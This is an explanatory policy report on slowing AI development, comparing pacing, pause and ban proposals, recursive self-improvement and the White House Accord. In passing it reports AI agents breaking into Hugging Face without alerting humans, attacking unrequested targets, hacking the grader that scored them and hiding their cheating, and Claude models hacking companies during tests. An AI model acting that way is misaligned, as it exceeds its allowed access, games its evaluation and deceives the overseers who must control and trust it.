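# Should AI development be slowed, and how could a society decide which AI systems it needs?

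## Background: what an AI system is and which choices are open

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise take human thought, such as translating a letter or reading an X-ray. The companies that make it are improving it so quickly that many people, including some who run those companies, want them to slow down. Some people wanted this before the current alarm about AI. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They found that whether to slow AI down or speed it up was one of three main debates about the technology.

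In September 2026 that debate became a central issue in American politics. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company, publicly resigned and accused it and its competitor OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a deliberate slowdown, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed. President Trump rejected the idea, as The New York Times reported in *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*.

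Whatever its view on speed, a country could also ask the narrower question of whether it needs a particular kind of AI system, such as a companion chatbot for children or a program that ranks job applicants, and how it could decide that deliberately. Both questions depend on how companies make AI and where in that process anybody can refuse.

### From a model to a product

Most of the dispute concerns general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build it in stages. At its core is a model, a network of simple processing units whose connections each have a numerical strength, or "weight". Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images or sound. In pre-training, they run this data through the network, and an algorithm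 adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. After billions or trillions of examples, the result is a base model that has learned a broad range of patterns. In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen material, such as a large set of radiological images, or reward it for good answers and penalise it for bad ones.

Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This computing power, usually called compute, is the main reason so few companies can build a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the compute for one frontier training run cost about $500 million and expected the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. They also found that the compute behind the largest models had been growing about fivefold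 a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower growth rate, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and adds that nearly all of this computing power depends on a single chip foundry in Taiwan. Chips and data centres are expensive, bulky and hard to hide, so a government that wanted to limit what companies train would find them much easier to track than code.

Limiting compute is a less effective way to control AI development than it used to be, though. Since the start of 2025, more of the gains have come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when answering a question. Developers have also learned to train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and some have done it with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier because it needs a stronger model to copy, but it helps other developers catch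 up at low cost. A cap on very large training runs would therefore constrain the leading companies first and might barely affect the ones behind them.

An AI system is the product a person opens or buys, which developers make by combining one or more models with other software. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and content handling. Developers may also add a filter that blocks harmful requests, or tools and memory that let the system plan and act on a computer with little supervision. They call a system that can act in this way an agent. A second company can rent the model and build a customer service chatbot on it without training a model itself. In the slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan stresses the wide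 gap between models and systems, noting that tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful.

A society can restrict AI models or particular uses of them. If a company cancels a training run, it prevents every product that people would have built on the model, from cancer research tools to fraud kits. If a legislature bans the sale of chatbots as therapists, that product disappears, but other customers can still use the underlying model to write code. Restricting a use is more precise than restricting a model, but it has to be repeated for each new use.

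As of December 2026, the strongest AI models, working as agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 88 hours, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* Control has not kept pace with these abilities. In 2026, groups of OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face without alerting any human.

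### Where someone can refuse

Before an AI system reaches a person, someone has to pay for the computing, train a model, release it and put it to use. Different people make these decisions, and at each step they can refuse.

Most of the money for AI comes from a handful of American companies. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, about three times the figure of two years earlier and most of it for AI, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. Their investors have limited influence over this spending. In a November survey of fund managers cited in PYMNTS' *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, only 16 per cent wanted companies to raise capital spending, yet five of the largest technology firms had more than doubled theirs in a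 year. Governments also invest. Quartz reports private investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but adds that Chinese government funds have put an estimated $184 billion into the country's AI firms since 2000.

Some of this spending will be hard to undo. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports in *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* that five companies have committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, and that some of Meta's data centre leases run for up to 30 years. Not all of that is for AI. But a company that owes rent on a data centre until the 2050s has a strong reason to keep using it, whatever a parliament or the company's own engineers come to think of the products.

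Developers make the decisions about training. Industry produces over 90 per cent of notable models, by Stanford HAI's count, so universities and public laboratories have little say over the most advanced ones. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues describe such measures as largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to write some of them into law. A company can pause its own training. *The AI safety debate*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (post-training that uses rewards and penalties) after its security incidents. OpenAI could presumably also decide by itself to restart the run.

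A company releasing a model can keep it on its own servers and sell access, which lets it change or withdraw the system later, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where no one is monitoring. They also say that such models greatly benefit research and groups with little money. Developers can also postpone release. Meta delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has cited the delay to argue that companies already have enough reason to be careful without an industry-wide slowdown.

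However, a check at release would miss a lot, because companies first run their newest models internally, and outsiders know little about what happens there. The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its agents. Preventing a similar event would require acting earlier, at training, or setting rules for how companies may use models internally.

Far more people and institutions make decisions about using AI than about any other stage, including employers, hospitals, police forces, schools, parents, and anyone with a phone. Use is widespread but fairly limited. According to The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026), 88 per cent of surveyed organisations used AI in at least one part of their business in 2025, but in almost every function fewer than 10 per cent used agents. Generative AI accounted for 5.7 per cent of working hours in the United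 States in August 2025. These figures will have risen since. Lawmakers do regulate the use of AI, for example through the European Union's AI Act. Even so, Oldenburg and Papyshev argue in *The Stories We Govern By* that healthcare, policing and finance have adopted AI under little democratic oversight, as though its arrival were inevitable rather than a political choice.

### Why speed and need are separate questions

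The question of how fast general capability should grow concerns frontier models, and it is decided mainly when they are funded and trained. Whether a class of AI systems should exist, meaning a group of systems with the same function and the same users, depends mostly on decisions about release and use. People often argue as if settling one question would settle the other.

If every company stopped training more capable models tomorrow, a start-up could still use an existing model to launch a companion app for eight-year-olds next spring. Companion apps already have tens of millions of users, and a pause on training would not settle anything about such a product. It might even lead to more of them, because The National argues for a slowdown on the grounds that it would give businesses time to put existing models to work.

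Now suppose that a health ministry, after a careful inquiry, concludes that its hospitals need a system to help read scans. Developers might make one by training an existing model further on radiological images. The ministry's "yes" is then no reason to want a model ten times larger, and someone who thinks the frontier should stop where it is could support the hospital system without contradiction. (It would be a reason if existing models could not do the job, so the point has to be checked for each class.)

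Whether to slow AI development and which AI systems a society needs become the same question for one class of system, AI that does AI research, because allowing that use also allows general capability to grow faster.

### Recursive self-improvement

In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines repeatedly improve themselves. People now call this recursive self-improvement, but they use the term loosely. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam complains that it covers everything from AI making human researchers more productive to AI bootstrapping itself. The useful sense is the stricter one, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human work. When Amodei speaks of early signs of recursive self-improvement, he means that AI increasingly helps researchers build the next generation, which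 is only a step towards the strict sense.

Whether the process would run away depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose, as a simplification, that one unit of progress speeds up research enough to produce *r* more units, which produce *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the extra progress dies away and the total is 1/(1 − *r*) units. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger than it is to sustain itself. In this simplified model, that puts *r* between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback would add between 11 and 25 per cent to progress and then fade. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

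METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, studied Anthropic's internal progress and guessed that AI caused most, perhaps 80 per cent, of the recent acceleration. Noahpinion notes that METR used Anthropic's own index of capability and data that are not public, which makes the guess hard for outsiders to judge. The guess does not strictly contradict Naam, because AI can speed up research considerably while *r* remains below 1. Forecasters disagreed even before this evidence appeared. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues report, AI specialists gave a median chance of 20 per cent that six years of progress would soon fit into two, while experienced general forecasters gave 8 per cent.

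This number matters because a strong loop could leave little time to decide about particular products, so a society would have to apply restraint at the training stage. If the loop is weak, a society can decide about one class of system at a time.

### The camps

Four positions recur in the debate over AI, though Texas Public Radio lists more, and people do not always stay in one. Some people fear catastrophe, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, and the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who, according to The Standard's *Doomers and boosters*, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Accelerationists such as the investor Marc Andreessen want AI sooner because they expect it to cure diseases and raise living standards. Many of them also suspect that large companies favour regulation because it would crush smaller rivals.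 A third group, which includes the prominent computer scientist Timnit Gebru, cares most about harms already under way, such as biased hiring software and mass surveillance, and regards talk of a future superintelligence as a distraction. A fourth group sees AI as an ordinary technology. Sayash Kapoor, on a Carnegie Endowment podcast, compared it to electricity or the internet, with effects that unfold over decades, although Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

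The camps are partly arguing about different questions. Those who fear catastrophe mostly argue about speed, while Gebru's side is closer to asking which systems society needs. Oldenburg and Papyshev found that the Distributed AI Research Institute, in its research philosophy, defends refusing harmful systems even when engineers could build them. They studied only one text for each of three camps, so their account may not fit every member. Party politics is a poor guide to people's positions. In September 2026 the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's strategist, both called for restrictions on AI at a conference in Washington, but disagreed about which ones.

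## What slowing, pausing and banning AI each mean

Sanders and Bannon could both call for restrictions on AI and still want different things, because restrictions can take many forms. One proposal would lengthen the time between a model and its successor, another would have stopped the largest training runs for six months, and a third would make it a crime to build a certain kind of AI system. People often attack one of these proposals with an argument that only works against another. For example, they tell someone who wants more time between models that nobody can stop AI.

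### Four features of a restraint

Slowing, pausing and banning AI are all forms of restraint, meaning any deliberate limit on which AI systems people develop or how fast they develop them. Anyone who proposes a restraint has to decide what it limits, whom it binds, when it ends and who checks that it is followed.

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. It is hard to check because an inspector would have to measure how fast a company is progressing or how long it waits between steps.

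A pause is a temporary stop to a defined kind of development. If it ends on a set date, everyone knows roughly what they will give up. A pause that ends when some condition holds is a conditional stop, and its length depends on who judges the condition. It could end within weeks if the condition is easy to meet, but it is a ban in practice if nobody can meet the condition.

A ban prohibits a kind of AI system or a kind of use, with no built-in end. It stays in force until its opponents persuade legislators to repeal it, whereas supporters of a pause with an end date have to argue for it again when that date arrives.

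A condition can also determine when a restraint starts. In June 2026 Anthropic promised to slow down only if every rival did the same. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* called this a pledge the company would never have to keep, because one rival would always refuse.

The main proposals since 2023 differ on all four features. Several concern superintelligence, which usually means AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

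| Proposal | What it limits | Whom it binds | Until when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | At least six months | Nobody named |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named |
| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | Use of a new frontier model to build its successor | Frontier companies | 60 to 90 days for each model, or longer | A government agency |
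| Anthropic's own delay, November 2026 | Pre-training of its next model | Anthropic | January 2027, or later | Anthropic |
| Sanders–Casar bill: the pause | Systems above a set amount of training compute | Everyone under US law | A new department has staff and rules | The new department |
| Sanders–Casar bill: the ban | Superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits | Everyone under US law | No end | The new department |
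| White House Accord, September 2026 | Neither capability nor speed | Six companies | No end date | The companies and auditors they hire |

### Early calls for a stop

In March 2023, technology leaders published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a later bill, reproduces their demand that the pause be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The companies carried on training after the letter was published.

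The letter is now mainly of historical interest, but later proposals share a weakness in its wording. Nobody can be sure before a training run whether the resulting model will be "more powerful" than GPT-4. The threshold is also out of date because today's leading models are all far beyond GPT-4. The same wording would now stop almost all frontier training, although the signatories meant to stop only the next step.

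The statement of October 2025, which Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed, dropped the date. Its signatories asked for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that companies could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the idea, as Senate Legislative Counsel (2026) records in its draft of the same bill. This is a conditional stop with demanding conditions, though people often call it a ban. The signatories did not say who would decide that scientists agree or that the public has consented. Hinton fears catastrophe while Kapoor compares AI to electricity, so scientific consensus could take decades, and a company eager to start could claim it much sooner.

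The bill, which Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026, would halt all new construction or upgrading of AI data centres. According to the text in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the halt would last until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium". Congress would therefore decide when the moratorium ends. If it deadlocked, the moratorium would stay in force, whereas deadlock today leaves companies free to build. The bill restricts an input to AI development, so companies could still train models in the data centres they already have.

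### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, of 12 September 2026, asks for something milder. Companies would take enough time to safeguard their models and align them (make them behave as people intend), and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

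He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would first give a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they could inspect how it trains models as well as test the finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China, while keeping their restrictions on chip exports.

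Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said that OpenAI would also let in evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The companies have since narrowed that promise somewhat. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits them with letting evaluators in but complains that they have not given them full employee-like access, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. The three September steps also left open how fast development should go, such as whether the next model should come in three months or three years.

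Amodei was more specific on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation, which Common Dreams (2026) describes as follows:

1. Companies must assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
2. Independent testers must examine models, and the government can block those it judges unsafe.
3. Evaluators must work inside companies with employee-like access.
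4. Companies may have to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.
5. Companies must meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei also wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits.

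Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet his fifth principle is a conditional stop, since any company that could not meet the thresholds would have to hold its models where they were until it did. He rejects a stop for the whole industry except in one case, writing that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build AI safely. Only Anthropic would judge whether that condition was met, and thezvi objects that Amodei never explains how he would find out.

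#### What a waiting period can do

The fourth principle is the only one that includes a number, so we can roughly estimate its effect. Suppose developers must wait *W* days before using a new model for research, and that the model can then help them build its successor in *B* days. Each generation then takes *W* + *B* days. In a runaway process, *B* would shrink towards zero as the models improved, but each generation would still take at least *W* days. A 90-day wait would therefore limit an intelligence explosion to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six.

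The wait would do much less to slow ordinary acceleration. Researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited, so each link would delay them by fewer than *W* days. Even if all their work stopped during each wait, it would take four links at 90 days each to add up to the one extra year that Amodei hoped for. The rule also doesn't limit how much better each model is than the last.

This supports a complaint by Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, that the waiting periods were too short and that nothing Amodei proposed would prevent AI progress from speeding up dramatically. Yoon seems to be right about acceleration, unless legislators set the thresholds in the fifth principle high enough to bind. Amodei's waiting periods are better understood as a safeguard against the extreme case of full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks AI may be capable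 of in the near future.

#### What Anthropic has done itself

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* points out that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everybody. With a 14-day wait, the chain could have 26 links a year. The company exempts work on alignment, security and safety from the rule and decides for itself which work counts. That decision matters because the same experiment can often advance both safety and capabilities. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

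Anthropic also reports that it moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He said the company used the time to move staff to security work, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. By the definitions above, this is a very narrow pause, covering one training run at one company.

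Tech Trenches asks how anybody outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened, since no outsider saw the original start date or will see training begin. The same blogger supplies some evidence that it did. Anthropic already told investors in its share prospectus of 26 October that it had delayed pre-training a new model "for more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay probably happened. But the prospectus cannot show whether the work done in those weeks was enough to justify starting again, and Anthropic alone will decide that.

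#### Doubts about the plan and its author

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, argue against approving models one at a time. They say scientists and regulators do not know how to tell reliably how dangerous a model could become, so a company might pass every test and continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for the second and fifth principles, which depend on tests. It is less of a problem for the waiting period, which an inspector can check using only the dates and a record of how the company uses its models. thezvi has a related worry that a company could easily write a risk assessment that satisfied the law and revealed little.

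Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about keeping AI under control but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies, which can afford large legal teams, to write the rules to suit themselves.

Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research group LawAI, agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic means them. Bullock says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October that would have overridden certain state AI laws. It would also have stopped the government from blocking dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophe. A month later, Amodei asked for nearly the opposite. He has promised to make passing the five principles one of his top priorities. To settle the matter, Bullock says, somebody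 should write the strong bill that the essay describes, and Anthropic should say publicly whether it supports it. Hypocrisy on Anthropic's part would not make Amodei's proposals bad, but it would make them less likely to become law.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced their bill on 23 September 2026. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence, a conditional stop on advanced AI systems and a licensing system. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the stop would apply at once to advanced AI systems, which the official summary defines as those trained with 10^25 or more operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). The stop would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.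 After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The penalties include up to 20 years in prison for people and what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" for companies. The sponsors compare these penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill would also have the department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

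The condition for ending the pause is administrative and has little to do with safety. Congress could prolong the pause for years by refusing to fund the department's staff, while a president who wanted to end it could hire quickly and issue lenient rules.

#### Which models each wording would catch

The definition of superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* changed during September. Sanders and Casar's first summary covered any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", including systems that somebody could easily modify to reach that level.

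This wording would have covered products already on sale. A model that finishes a programmer's day of work, translates between dozens of languages and solves hard math problems matches people across a broad range of tasks on any ordinary reading. Because of the clause about modification, it would probably also have covered base models that a company could bring to this level with more post-training.

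The version of 23 September is narrower. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes it as covering "an AI that exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". An AI must now exceed human performance rather than match it, and do so across "most" domains rather than "a broad range". Which systems this covers still depends on which humans a court uses for comparison. Today's best models arguably qualify already if the comparison is with an average adult, who cannot confidently write software or read a legal contract, but probably none qualify if it is with the best specialist in each field. Stan describes the definition as covering "most domains or tasks", which makes it even less certain what counts as "most", because lawyers can choose how many tasks to divide a job into.

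A second part of the definition covers systems able to destroy or disempower humanity. In the first summary, this included "undermining" the United States government, which a system might do by spreading false rumours about an election. The September version mentions only overthrowing the government, a much higher threshold that nobody could test directly.

These changes matter less than they seem to, because the bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines this as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six such traits. No one may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Among the others, Roll Call mentions the capacity to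 help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

Reason's writer, Del Schlangen, argues that this would outlaw the models that leading companies are developing today. The sponsors' own press release supports his argument, stating that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI". One could dispute whether a model that roughly doubles a company's rate of progress, as METR estimated for Anthropic's, "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill also covers automation, without a similar qualifier. The trait of deceiving humans is even easier to find. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the Hugging Face break-in and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

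If Schlangen is right, the leading companies could wait out the pause until the department opened, apply for a charter and find that the ban made their models illegal anyway. The sponsors do leave a way out, because the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Casar also says that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. Removing knowledge of how to make a virus might work. Removing the ability to do AI research would be much harder, because that research consists largely of writing code and running experiments, which many customers buy these models to do.

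Schlangen also objects that the bill would punish people for what a system could do, even if it has harmed nobody. This objection is weaker, since the law already forbids people to build nuclear weapons whether or not they intend to use them. It becomes stronger when combined with his point that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Developers who could go to prison need to know what is illegal, and they cannot tell from the phrase "could lead to".

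#### Whether a better definition exists

A ban can define the forbidden systems by their abilities or by the compute used to train them. A definition based on abilities targets what people fear, but inspectors can measure abilities only once the model exists, and Westover and Sheffield's doubt about such tests applies to a ban as much as to Amodei's thresholds. Compute is easy to count, and regulators can know the amount before training starts. But it is only a rough guide to danger, and distillation lets developers make capable models with far less of it.

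A compute threshold also goes out of date. According to Congress Docket, S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the Sanders–Casar summary. At the growth rates that Bengio and colleagues and Stanford HAI give for the largest models, 3.3-fold to fivefold a year, training compute grows tenfold in 17 to 23 months. To allow for this, the bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which Congress must approve. The bill's definition of superintelligence lists long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman performance, so it might exclude a highly capable system that only answers questions.

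In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. A short bill could be clearer than the long one if it used the term in its strict sense. It would then ban nothing that exists today but would still forbid the process that frightens people most. But when an interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar referred to the longer bill, which, Schlangen notes, uses the phrase once and never defines it.

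The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that the bill's supporters include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but that its chances in Congress were poor when the sponsors introduced it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Others oppose any compulsory American pause without an international agreement, because American law cannot stop a laboratory in another country.

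### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, and an executive order issued the same day directed officials to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The Accord therefore concerns models companies already make, while Sanders and Casar use almost the same word for a machine they want nobody to build.

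The companies agreed to four layers of control, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They will monitor their models during training and deployment, particularly for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an outside auditor will assess them independently. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

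A company could keep every promise in the Accord and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed, so the Accord does not amount to pacing, a pause or a ban. Its outside auditor also may not be the same as Amodei's embedded evaluator, although Amodei has said that the Accord advocates similar steps. An auditor who visits to check the controls may never see the daily decisions that an evaluator with an employee's access would see.

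Critics mostly point out that the Accord is voluntary. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the Accord has no penalties or means of enforcement and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Casar had already said of such voluntary commitments that no other industry works this way. But the signatories agreed that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

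On 3 December the White House set deadlines for some of the promises, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors is thus a month before the deadline for the standards, which the companies will write themselves.

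## The case for slowing down and the cost of delay

Supporters of pacing, pauses and bans disagree about what to do, but most of them rely on the same argument. Written out as premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe, such as people permanently losing control of it.
2. The research that could lower this risk needs time.
3. A slower pace would supply the time, and people would use it well.
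4. The fall in risk would be worth more than what people lose by waiting.

If all four premises are true, companies should slow down, or governments should make them. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, thinks opponents often avoid the argument's main point. If they admit that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by restraining AI, he says, their position for those scenarios amounts to "our plan is to die". That is a fair reply to anyone who opposes restraint on principle, but it doesn't establish how likely those scenarios are or how much a society should give up to prepare for them. Each of the four premises also faces a serious objection.

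### How serious the risk is

In 2023, people who feared losing control of AI had to argue mostly from theory, but they can now point to incidents. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in as a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* (Anderson Morris) reports that Claude models hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests in July, and that Anthropic later disclosed another such case. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models would get out of control from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower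 AI race* (The Indian Express).

These incidents are good evidence that agents will sometimes pursue a goal by means nobody authorised, to the detriment of people uninvolved in the test. They are much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe. Amodei himself says nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. His case depends on the extrapolation that agents with the same faults and greater abilities could do far more harm. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Even that would fall well short of human extinction, so supporting the premise still requires an argument about what more capable systems would do.

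People who see AI as an ordinary technology reject the extrapolation. If AI spreads as slowly as Kapoor expects, people can deal with the dangers as they appear, as they did with cars and aircraft. On this view, the 2026 incidents look like industrial accidents. A company tested powerful software in a flawed environment, and the remedy is to fix the flaws.

The incidents don't rule out this reading. However, the slow spread of AI through the economy protects people only from harms that arise in ordinary use. The Hugging Face break-in started inside a company that was testing its own agents, and it would have happened even if no hospital or bank had ever bought one. Someone who rejects the premise because they expect slow adoption must therefore also expect that the systems inside the laboratories won't become much more dangerous, or that the companies will contain them.

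Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* takes a middle position. It accepts that AI is progressing rapidly towards automating AI research, but finds it less clear how much this will accelerate capabilities or create severe risks. It still recommends some preparation, partly because a public backlash could otherwise lead to badly reasoned policies such as broad bans on data centres.

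Estimates of the risk vary widely. Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, gives more than a 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses 15 per cent, based on surveys of experts about the transition to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's worked example uses a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if companies develop AI at full speed. None of these figures is a measurement, and Amodei objects to treating the risk as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because it depends on what developers and governments do. He is probably right, and this supports the case for restraint, since waiting would achieve nothing if the odds were fixed.

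### Whether safety research needs time

Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, which meant that studying them could reveal little about alignment. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong, so he thinks the year or two he hopes to gain would be worth having now.

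His point about bacteria also weakens his argument. If safety researchers learn most from advanced models, a slowdown also delays the models they need. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's account of a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, describes a proposal that follows from this. A "surgical pause" would come just before companies built dangerous AI, when researchers had the best models to study. However, nobody may know when that moment has arrived.

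The philosopher Nick Bostrom models this idea in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He assumes that safety work advances at a moderate pace until companies have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. Researchers can then examine the real system and use it to speed up their own work. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, a few slower years, and very little progress after that. He advises going "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. Bostrom and Amodei both want to spend extra time on safety once models are good enough to learn from, and they disagree mainly about whether today's models are good enough yet.

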